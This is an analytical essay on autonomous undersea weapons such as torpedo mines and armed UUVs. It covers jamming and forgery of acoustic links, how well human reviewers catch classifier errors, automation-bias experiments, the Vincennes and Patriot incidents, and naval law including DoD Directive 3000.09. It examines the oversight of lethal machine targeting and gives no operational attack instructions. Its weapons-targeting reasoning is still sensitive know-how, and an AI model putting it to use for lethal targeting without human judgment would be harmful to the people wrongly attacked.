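Ordinary noise can corrupt a message as well as mask it, and without error correction a single flipped bit might change "hold" into "fire". Widmer, Lev and Costabile, who worked on an early long-range system at Johns Hopkins University, describe a 32-bit message received 100 nautical miles from its source. Fading could turn an "on" bit off, and noise could turn an "off" bit on. In the first sea test they added 28 bits to each message to correct such errors.

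An enemy could also forge a message, or record a genuine one and replay it later. A forged stop order disarms a minefield, and a forged approval could make a weapon attack a neutral vessel. The usual defences are encryption and authentication, which shows that a message came from someone holding a secret key. The 2016 minefield request called for standard encryption. *Towards Secure and Interoperable Underwater Acoustic Communications* (Hamilton, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a NATO research group's work on the problem. Part of the problem is that security data takes up space in the message. A common 128-bit authentication code fills a quarter of a 64-byte burst and takes more than eight seconds to send at 15 bits per second.

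Authentication does not prevent jamming, in which an enemy blocks the link with noise. GeoSpectrum claims its system has worked during powerful sonar transmissions in the same frequency band, which is encouraging but not the same as withstanding a determined attempt to block it. The effect of jamming depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it needs an officer's consent to fire, jamming lets the enemy's submarines pass unharmed, which gives the enemy a strong reason to try it. If it can fire unless an officer vetoes the attack, jamming blocks the veto and leaves the weapon free to fire. An enemy would rarely want that near its own submarines, but it might accept the risk when it expects a neutral country's submarine to pass.

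## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's errors

The comparison of consent and veto assumed that an officer who receives a report decides correctly nine times in ten. To do that, an officer needs evidence that the machine lacked, time to weigh it, the skill to judge it and the authority to refuse. The notice about the neutral submarine gave the duty officer in the imagined strait that evidence. Without it, the officer would probably have approved the attack.

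An officer can miss an error because the weapon has filtered the evidence. If it sends only the ten seconds of sound that best match a submarine, it leaves out whatever might have raised a doubt. An officer may also have the authority to refuse but be discouraged from using it. One who has to justify every refusal to an admiral, but never an approval, will probably refuse less and less often.

### What a reviewer adds to the numbers

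The classifier in the earlier example flagged 4.75 permitted targets and 9.95 others out of every 1,000 contacts. The table shows what three kinds of reviewer would do with those proposed attacks.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals stopped | Right proposals stopped | Right attacks left | Wrongful attacks left | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
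| Has separate evidence | 80% | 10% | 4.28 | 1.99 | 68% |
| Mostly repeats the machine's view | 20% | 10% | 4.28 | 7.96 | 35% |
| Refuses half of everything at random | 50% | 50% | 2.38 | 4.98 | 32% |

To get the odds that an attack is right after review, multiply the odds before review by

(share of right proposals approved) ÷ (share of wrong proposals approved).

Before review, the odds that a proposed attack is right are 4.75 to 9.95, or 0.48. The reviewer with separate evidence approves 90% of right proposals and 20% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The reviewer who mostly repeats the machine's view approves 90% and 80%, which multiplies them by only 1.125. For 95% of attacks to be right, a reviewer who approves 90% of right proposals could approve only about one in 44 wrong ones.

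A navy could get about the same improvement without a reviewer by raising the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, raising it from 0.02 to about 0.17 would also leave 4.28 right attacks, with 1.8 wrongful ones. That is slightly better than the good reviewer's result and far better than the poor one's. A reviewer is therefore useful mainly for catching errors that the score doesn't reveal, such as a neutral submarine with a score of 0.96.

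### Why shared evidence produces shared errors

The harmless contacts that reach a reviewer are unusually hard to identify, because the classifier has already dismissed the rest. Suppose that the classifier flags 10 of the 995 harmless contacts, all fishing boats whose engines sound very like a submarine. A sonar expert who listens to all 995 recordings correctly dismisses the other 985 contacts but mistakes eight of the ten boats for submarines. The expert is then right about more than 99% of the harmless contacts but catches only two of the classifier's ten errors.

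Reviewers can catch the machine's errors without being better than it overall, as long as they make different mistakes. A less skilled reviewer with a radar plot showing a fishing boat at the target's position would catch more of those errors.

Reports that agree may also share a source of error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and the gunners may have been watching the same movement, and an intercept showing that enemies are near doesn't identify who is moving on a particular slope.

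Working with a machine can also make a reviewer less independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had used a biased AI aid kept making the same kind of error without it. An officer who has reviewed one classifier's proposals for a year may have learned from it what a submarine sounds like, and so may miss its errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

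Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite fault, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds the cadet then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

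In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The trial totals behind those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

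The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that, because the cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task before they received any advice. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would produce.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. In a submarine hunt, a rate that high would let many targets escape, but the true rate is uncertain. The number of trials in this analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include trials in which people kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

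Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random however the researchers described the adviser. A naval officer would similarly depend on what the manufacturer and the testers said about a classifier.

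Two of the same authors, Horowitz and Kahn, had earlier given the test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI might therefore make reviewers more trusting, although the differences are small and the figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones.

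In the experiment closest to naval work, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty personnel trained for the job searched sonar images of the sea floor for threatening objects. An imperfect automatic aid circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. While still fresh, they accepted about 27% of the wrong circles and rejected about 22% of the correct ones.

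If a reviewer did the same with the classifier's proposals, 3.7 right attacks and 2.7 wrongful ones would remain, so 58% of the attacks would be right. A threshold of 0.50 would also leave 3.7 right attacks, but only 0.45 wrongful ones. The comparison is rough because the operators judged still images of objects on the seabed, and a submarine's sound may be easier or harder to judge. But the operators were trained and doing their own kind of work, and they fell well short of nine in ten.

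Smith and colleagues also kept the operators awake for 24 hours. This didn't clearly change how often they accepted wrong circles or rejected right ones, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. By the last session they were more confident about their false alarms than they had been when rested. Headquarters may therefore gain little extra information when a tired reviewer says they are sure about an approval.

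*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often deferred to a machine when identifying enemies. The researchers showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then asked them to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58% of the time. Their accuracy was 72% at first but fell to 54% after the robot disagreed.

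These results may differ from the cadets' partly because participants had less to check the machine's answer against. The cadets had a guide to the features of each aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues removed the enemy and civilian markings before asking their question, so participants could compare the robot's answer only with a fading memory. An officer who receives a position and a score but no recording is closer to the situation of Holbrook's participants. In both experiments people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, so answering first doesn't reliably prevent people from deferring to the machine.

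Experience with the task also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts a task unlike their usual work. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs.

Machine advice can make human decisions better as well as worse. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, reports that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles decided faster and more accurately when they received recommendations. Extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

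Whether a reviewer catches the machine's errors depends partly on what the machine shows them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that showing how an aid reached its advice helped people use it accurately, whereas showing its confidence did not. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of an aid for avoiding ship collisions, similarly found that explaining beforehand which variables the aid used helped people judge when to follow it, and that adding a measure of confidence brought no further gain. If this applies to sonar, an acoustic message with room for only a few bytes should prioritize the reasons for a classification, such as which tones matched, over the confidence score.

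A more accurate classifier may make its reviewer less reliable. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. At a threshold of 0.95, the classifier in the earlier example makes one wrong proposal for every 95 or so right ones. A mine that detects 800 contacts in 90 days would make its first wrong proposal after nearly 13 years, on average. A reviewer who had approved every proposal until then would have little reason to doubt that one.

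### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's investigators found from the recorded data that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But members of the crew had told Rogers that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought these errors were probably due in large part to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. One officer warned that the aircraft might be an airliner. A crewman had checked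 the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left late.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion because, in their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That slightly overstates what Aegis did. It supplied the correct height and code, but people had to interpret them, and the large displays didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

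A person consented to this attack, so requiring consent would not have prevented it, but a fixed rule against firing at a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code might have. People have since cited the case to argue for more automation as well as less. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the incidents that prompted the study of how AI could improve naval decisions.

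### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, the Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the Patriot crew fired.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while a 2026 paper by ARI, a US policy group, puts the operator's time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had yet to arrive, so they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have had. The crew had the authority to refuse but little evidence to base a refusal on.

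The Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person had to take a deliberate step before any missile could launch. But on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. ARI, citing a study by the Army psychologist John Hawley, reports that an officer ordered launchers to "ready" to prepare them. Because a target was already in the system, the order started an automatic engagement. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

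A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units. This created potentially millions of encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The same risk would apply to a minefield in a busy strait, where the mines would encounter many passing vessels. Its owners might change its settings by remote order, as the Patriot officer did, and they would need to know exactly what each order makes the mines do.

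### The Soviet submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers tracked down the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the news apparently never reached the submarine, which carried a nuclear-armed torpedo. B-59 had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat aboard was exhausting the crew.

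The best-known account, published in 2002, comes from Vadim Orlov, a radio-intercept officer on the submarine. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He said Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface. In popular retellings, but not in Orlov's account, all three had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused. Other veterans of the mission have disputed that Savitsky ever gave the order to prepare the torpedo.

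Arkhipov gave a different account at a conference in 1997. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, fired their guns nearby and dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights. The captain could have taken this for an attack, dived and responded as if at war.

If Orlov is right, the conversation helped because Arkhipov had enough rank to disagree with the captain, Savitsky, and was not commanding the boat. The officers heard the same explosions as Savitsky, but could ask whether explosions that left the hull intact were an attack. A classifier trained to recognise depth charges might have identified the sound correctly but misinterpreted it as an attack.

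It is hard to estimate a success rate from this. People retell the story of B-59 because nobody fired, and far more often than the story of Seawolf, where people also made every decision. Arkhipov's presence was partly luck, since most of the submarines on the mission carried no chief of staff. A navy that wanted the same protection would have to give someone outside the chain of command the standing to object, and make sure that person was awake and reachable.

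### The debate about speed

Some militaries want human review to take less time because machines can now find targets faster than people can examine them. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, helped one US Army corps do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They add that US forces have used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, cutting work from hours or days to minutes. The military argument is that a slow review can get people on one's own side killed, because the target may move or shoot in the meantime.

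*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the opposing case from a congressional hearing on 16 September. Witnesses warned that human approval might not give people control if AI leaves them too little time to intervene. Ramos accepts that AI could have helped him by pointing out contradictions in his reports, but argues that a person should still make the decision in close combat on land. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work in emptier places, including the open ocean.

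ARI accepts much of the military case for autonomy, including that it is most useful when an enemy has cut communications. But nobody can stop a mistake under those conditions. ARI proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. The five-second figure is based partly on research into how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene. People learn almost nothing useful in less than about three seconds, and the gains shrink after about seven.

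Five seconds seems too short even by ARI's reasoning. The paper argues that an operator who has less than ten seconds, as the Patriot operator probably did by its account, is only watching an automatic decision. A longer minimum would be easy to meet in most submarine hunts, where an attacker often has many minutes.

Volume also puts much less pressure on reviewers in undersea warfare. At 14.7 proposals per 1,000 contacts and 800 contacts in 90 days, the classifier in the example would produce about one proposal a week. A navy could have an expert spend an hour on each one, if it could get the recording ashore. Speed matters more when a submarine is close enough to attack a carrier or a torpedo is already on its way.

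### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

If reviewers can't examine everything, a machine could decide the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to them. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) gives a method for choosing which cases to refer. The machine compares the expected loss from deciding each case itself with the expected loss from a human decision, and refers the cases where a human decision would reduce the loss most. People make more mistakes as their workload grows, so the method also limits how many cases it refers.

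The researchers tested human review on a simulated radar screen, giving participants two minutes to judge each batch of 30 objects. The analysis included 14 participants. They needed about 12 seconds per object, so they could not properly judge more than about ten per batch. Choosing cases for review by expected benefit led to significantly less serious errors than sending a fixed number without looking at the evidence.

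The human participants followed a more detailed decision rule than the machine. If they applied it perfectly, they would label 4.6% of harmless objects as hostile, while the machine's rule mislabelled 18%. Kaza and colleagues also assume that, given an object's true identity, the person's evidence is independent of the machine's. This assumption fails when the person and the machine both work from the same poor recording.

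The same reasoning shows how far "uncertain" should stretch for a weapon. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a contact is a permitted target, and let *F* and *M* again be the losses from a wrongful attack and a missed target. For a contact above the firing threshold, review is worth having when

(share of wrong proposals stopped) × (1 − *p*)*F* > (share of right proposals stopped) × *pM*.

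If *F* is 19 times *M*, the firing threshold is 0.95. If the reviewer stops 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones, review is worthwhile up to a *p* of about 0.993. If the reviewer stops only 20% of wrong proposals, review is still worthwhile up to about 0.974. The neutral submarine with a score of 0.96 should therefore go to a person in both cases, if the link allows it. A navy that referred only contacts near 0.5 would waste its reviewers' time.

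*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes a US Army War College design that also takes account of the commander's tolerance for risk. The commander sets that tolerance on a dial, and the software combines the setting with the AI's confidence in each target. People check every stage if both are low, and the AI runs every stage except final approval if both are high. The software blends the rules between those extremes, so that a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts half as "moderate" and half as "high". This avoids a sudden change in supervision when the score moves by one point.

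The design's weakness is that it can miss errors the machine makes with high confidence. The Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident would have sent few of its mistakes for review. The machine could likewise mistake an unfamiliar research vehicle for a submarine with too much confidence to trigger a review. A commander under attack is also likely to turn up the dial, which reduces checking of every target, including those unrelated to the attack.

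Lowrance and colleagues still have an officer authorise the attack. When the machine is confident but wrong, however, no analyst re-examines the sensor data, and the officer would see a target that had passed every automatic stage without being marked as doubtful. If a submerged weapon referred only uncertain contacts to a human, nobody would review a confident error before the torpedo was launched.

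### Audits, second sensors and review before deployment

Random audits can find errors that the machine scored with high confidence because the audits don't depend on that score. A navy could send a random tenth of the high-scoring contacts to an expert. Lowrance and colleagues recommend a related check for missed targets, in which analysts examine some of the sensor data without cues from the AI.

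Audits are a poor way to prevent individual accidents. If an expert reviews one in ten contacts and recognises 80% of the errors among them, each error has an 8% chance of discovery. About nine errors would have to occur before the navy had an even chance of noticing one. If the weapons were armed, the other eight could be wrongful attacks. Errors made by listening capsules that carry no torpedoes are harmless, so a navy should do most of its auditing before it arms anything. It could also slip known false contacts into a reviewer's ordinary work to measure how many the reviewer stops and to give the reviewer practice at refusing.

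A second sensor can check every contact without a link to shore. If it confirmed 90% of real targets and only 5% of the classifier's errors, it would multiply the odds that a confirmed contact is a real target by 18. The share of correct attacks would rise from 32% to 90%, well above what the good human reviewer achieved. The sensor must measure something other than sound to do this. The British helicopter crews who looked for a magnetic trace after HMS Brilliant's attack in 1982 had such a check, because a steel hull leaves a magnetic trace and a whale does not. But a neutral submarine also has a steel hull, so a magnetic sensor would confirm the mistake in the strait.

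Before deployment, reviewers can take weeks instead of minutes. They can bring in people who know the strait's fishing fleets, ask which neutral navies operate the enemy's classes of submarine, and change the threshold, the map or the expiry date. ARI proposes a similar check for purchasing. A maker would have to show that its AI was reliable before winning a contract, and list its training data, known failures and suitable uses.

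This kind of review suits errors that every copy of a weapon would make, and it works even if the weapon receives no further messages from shore. But the reviewers judge a plan and never see a contact. They could have excluded the neutral submarine's route if they had known about it, but the submarine's navy did not announce the passage until weeks after the UUV had sailed.

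## What law and government policy require

The people who approve a UUV's plan before it sails have legal duties that they can't delegate to it. If the UUV sinks a neutral submarine in a strait weeks later, the neutral government will want to know what those people knew about the strait, what they could have found out, and why they set the limits they did. No treaty sets a minimum confidence score for identifying a target, but the law restricts whom a navy may attack, where and when, and some of those restrictions can be written directly as exclusion rules.

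### Lawful targets at sea

During an armed conflict between states, either side may attack the other's warships without warning anywhere outside neutral waters. An enemy submarine is a lawful target even if it is heading home and has not fired at anyone. A long delay between launch and attack therefore causes fewer legal problems underwater than on land, where a bridge may be a lawful target only while enemy forces are using it.

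The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets from everything else and to attack only the lawful ones. A country at war normally may not attack a neutral country's submarine, even though it is a warship and may be identical to an enemy one. Some enemy vessels are also exempt from attack. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), in which a group of lawyers and naval officers restated the law of war at sea, lists hospital ships, small coastal fishing boats and vessels on non-military scientific missions. A research UUV might be exempt under the last category, if it counts as a vessel.

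The law also protects enemy crews that surrender, which is a problem for a weapon that relies only on sound. In August 1941 the crew of the German submarine U-570 surfaced and surrendered to a British aircraft by showing a white cloth. The aircrew held fire, and other aircraft kept watch until ships arrived. A UUV relying on hydrophones would have missed the signal. A depth ceiling on its torpedo would have protected the surfaced crew anyway, but it would also have protected surfaced submarines that were still fighting.

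The law bars countries at war from fighting in neutral waters, which usually extend 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. A torpedo mine with CAPTOR's reach would have to lie at least 7.3 km outside those waters, plus a margin for errors in position, and its torpedo would have to stop before entering them.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an armed UUV may attack at all. Traditionally only warships may attack, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew. Some lawyers would count officers ashore as the crew, while others would treat the UUV as a weapon of the ship or base that launched it. The second view fits the definition more easily, but it makes less sense for a vehicle that patrols alone for a month.

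### How certain an attacker must be

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the main treaty on choosing targets, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they are unsure whether an object normally in civilian use, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts the underlying principle of distinction.

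These rules help less at sea than on land. Most of them protect people and objects on land and leave the law on combat between vessels unchanged. For naval operations, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The presumption also applies to doubt about how an object is being used, but in anti-submarine warfare the doubt is usually about what a contact is or whose it is. A neutral submarine is not a civilian object, so the presumption would not cover it.

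The *San Remo Manual* fills part of this gap. It calls on attackers to take all feasible measures to gather information and to limit their attacks to military objectives. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, adds that commanders must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders must therefore start by presuming that an unidentified submarine is not a target, and look for evidence that it is.

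Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law judges combatants on whether they acted reasonably and in good faith on the information they had or should have had. It does not require certainty, and an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used a similar test in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, which asked what it was reasonable to believe in the attacker's circumstances.

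Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten school buses for every armoured vehicle, it would attack about one bus for each armoured vehicle it destroyed. Trumbull would limit when and where the drone is used rather than change the classifier. The operator could send it out at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it 500 feet away from schools.

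This example supports exclusion rules, since limits on time and place can make a mediocre classifier acceptable. But it applies poorly to submarines. A navy that knows a neutral submarine's route can keep its weapons away from it, but can't choose a time when a hit would be harmless, because the crew is always aboard.

A numerical threshold can express part of what a reasonable commander must believe. A score of 0.96 from a classifier that testers have calibrated for the waters where it is used supports an attack better than the evidence most crews had in the Falklands. Relying on the score without evidence of calibration may be unreasonable.

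The legal duty also covers how the attacker reached the belief. If a weapon fires at a score of 0.96, above the threshold, when it could safely have listened for another five minutes, its owners may not have done everything feasible. An officer who had a notice about a neutral submarine but never read it may also have failed in this duty. A sensible rule would therefore combine a threshold with a minimum listening time and a check against the latest map.

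The score also ignores the legal differences between wrong targets. For a navy defending a carrier, where most false contacts are whales and rocks, the formula for expected losses gave a threshold of only 0.09. Firing at a rock does not break the rule of distinction. But if the remaining 91% included a sizeable chance of a neutral submarine, no reasonable commander could claim to believe that the contact was an enemy. Lawyers would need to know how likely each possible mistake is, which a single score does not show.

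Nobody has settled how much doubt should rule out an attack. When Britain joined the protocol, it stated that a related presumption about people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. A 5% chance of error might or might not count as substantial. Governments have good reasons to avoid setting a figure, since that risk is easier to defend when a submarine is about to attack a troopship than when it is passing through a strait. Any threshold a navy picks should therefore be a minimum, and meeting it should not count as proof that the attack was lawful.

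### Mines, and torpedoes that miss

The main treaty on naval mines is Hague Convention VIII of 1907. It was a response to the deaths of hundreds of Chinese sailors and fishermen, killed by drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The convention covers "automatic submarine contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. Moored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and unmoored ones within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Countries that lay moored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop monitoring the mines, they must announce the dangerous areas as soon as military needs permit.

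An encapsulated torpedo mine reacts to sound rather than contact, so the convention's literal text does not cover it. Most navies nevertheless accept that the convention's principles apply to newer mines. The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* treats them as a guide to lawful mining, even though newer weapons could not have been foreseen when the convention was written. In its 1986 judgment on American mining of Nicaraguan waters, the International Court of Justice likewise relied on the humanitarian principles behind the convention when it criticised the failure to warn shipping.

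For a torpedo mine, the principles suggest that the capsule should disable itself if its mooring breaks and should have an expiry date. Any announced danger area would also have to include everywhere the torpedo can reach, about 170 km² for each CAPTOR, because a ship could be in danger several kilometres from the capsule.

The convention also forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. This covers the torpedo once the capsule releases it, however the capsule itself is classified. But the rule was written for torpedoes that ran straight and either hit or missed. A modern torpedo may turn round and search again, so it is unclear whether it has "missed" after its first pass. The *San Remo Manual* avoids this problem by requiring torpedoes to sink or become harmless once they have completed their run. This allows a second pass but forbids leaving a live torpedo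 on the seabed.

Under the San Remo Manual, a country must announce the laying or arming of mines unless they can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives. On a strict reading, no weapon governed by a confidence threshold qualifies for this exception. A mine that attacks at a threshold of 0.95 will sometimes hit something else, and even a classifier that wrongly flags one contact in 4,000 does not limit attacks to military objectives. A navy that is overconfident in its classifier might still claim the exception and keep the minefield secret.

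The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which the US Naval War College published in 2023, is a newer restatement by another group of experts. It is meant to set out the law as it stands, whereas the San Remo Manual also includes some proposals for developing it. Both manuals treat mines as lawful weapons subject to limits that grew out of the Hague rules. Neither manual binds governments, and Hague VIII binds only its parties, which do not include Russia.

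### Peacetime

In peacetime, a foreign submarine's submerged presence does not make it a lawful target. On the high seas, it has complete immunity from other countries' jurisdiction. In a foreign country's territorial waters, it must normally travel on the surface and show its flag, although it may pass through many straits submerged. If it breaks this rule, the coastal state may order it to leave and take necessary steps to stop the intrusion, but this does not permit sinking it on detection.

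After a series of suspected Soviet intrusions, including one that led to a long hunt near Stockholm in 1982, Sweden went further than most countries and loosened its rules so that its forces could fire on submerged intruders in its inner waters. They never sank one, and biologists later found that herring releasing gas had made one of the recurring sounds the navy had attributed to submarines.

Outside such cases, a navy needs a claim of self-defence to attack a foreign submarine in peacetime. That claim depends on what the submarine has done or is about to do, and identifying its class, even with 99.9% confidence, provides no evidence of either. A weapon might recognise the sound of a torpedo launch, but somebody would still have to decide whether the launch was an exercise, a mistake or an attack. Meeting a confidence threshold designed for war therefore can't justify a peacetime attack,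 however high the threshold is set.

Mines also create legal risk in peacetime. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn of a minefield it must have known about. The court based the duty to warn on general considerations of humanity, because Hague VIII applies only in war.

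The US Navy's handbook distinguishes armed mines from controlled mines, which can't do any damage until they receive an arming order. It allows controlled mines in international waters in peacetime if they don't unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea. Arming by remote order therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one, since a person would have to decide that a war had begun before any mine could fire.

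### What the US directive requires

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. People often misread it as requiring a human to approve each attack.

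American officials deliberately chose the word "judgment" over "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation's argument that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". This describes an officer who receives a position and a score and simply presses "yes". The delegation also argued that people can exercise judgment through automation, for instance when they set a weapon's limits beforehand. That argument would allow a mine that nobody can contact, provided someone had considered its placement carefully enough.

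Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, and that it stops or requests further instructions if it can't. They also look at testing, legal reviews and risks to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process for urgent military need.

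Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. An interceptor that defends a carrier against incoming torpedoes could be exempt if an operator supervises it, as could a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected. A UUV that hunts submarines in a distant strait would need approval. So would a weapon that can switch between requiring an operator's consent and firing on its own, because the directive counts any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous.

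This partly answers a complaint in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that many weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their mode. The definitions are less helpful for a weapon under a human veto. The directive calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if it lets operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. In the earlier example, the report and the stop order both arrive in time in only 72% of cases, so the weapon does not seem to meet that description.

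Approval covers a particular use, so the weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, waters, target list or expected countermeasures change substantially. The officials must also see a plan for monitoring changes in its surroundings and data. These requirements are sensible because classifiers can fail in unfamiliar water, but a drone that returns every evening is much easier to monitor than a capsule on the seabed.

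The directive doesn't contain a confidence threshold, but its approach to risk is compatible with one. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and states that this doesn't mean eliminating the risk by never attacking. The threshold formula describes the same trade-off between wrongful attacks and missed targets. The directive also has the research under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Those could become numbers that a weapon must meet in testing, whereas a confidence threshold must be met before each shot.

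### Whether the directive covers Hammerhead

The directive excludes mines and manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided ones, but it includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Hammerhead has features of both excluded and included weapons, since it is a moored mine that releases a homing torpedo.

The directive's exclusion for mines probably covers Hammerhead. The navy buys it as a mine, encapsulated torpedoes had counted as mines for decades when officials wrote the directive, and the list of exclusions doesn't distinguish between kinds of mine. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the torpedo carries out the attack and is plainly a guided munition that picks its own target. The text doesn't settle the question because the directive doesn't define "mine".

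If the directive does not cover Hammerhead, the mine does not need the senior review, even though it waits for months and chooses its own target. A UUV doing much the same job has to pass that review twice. Other Pentagon rules still require a legal review of any new weapon, but that review does not necessarily cover how well a mine's classifier performs in a particular strait.

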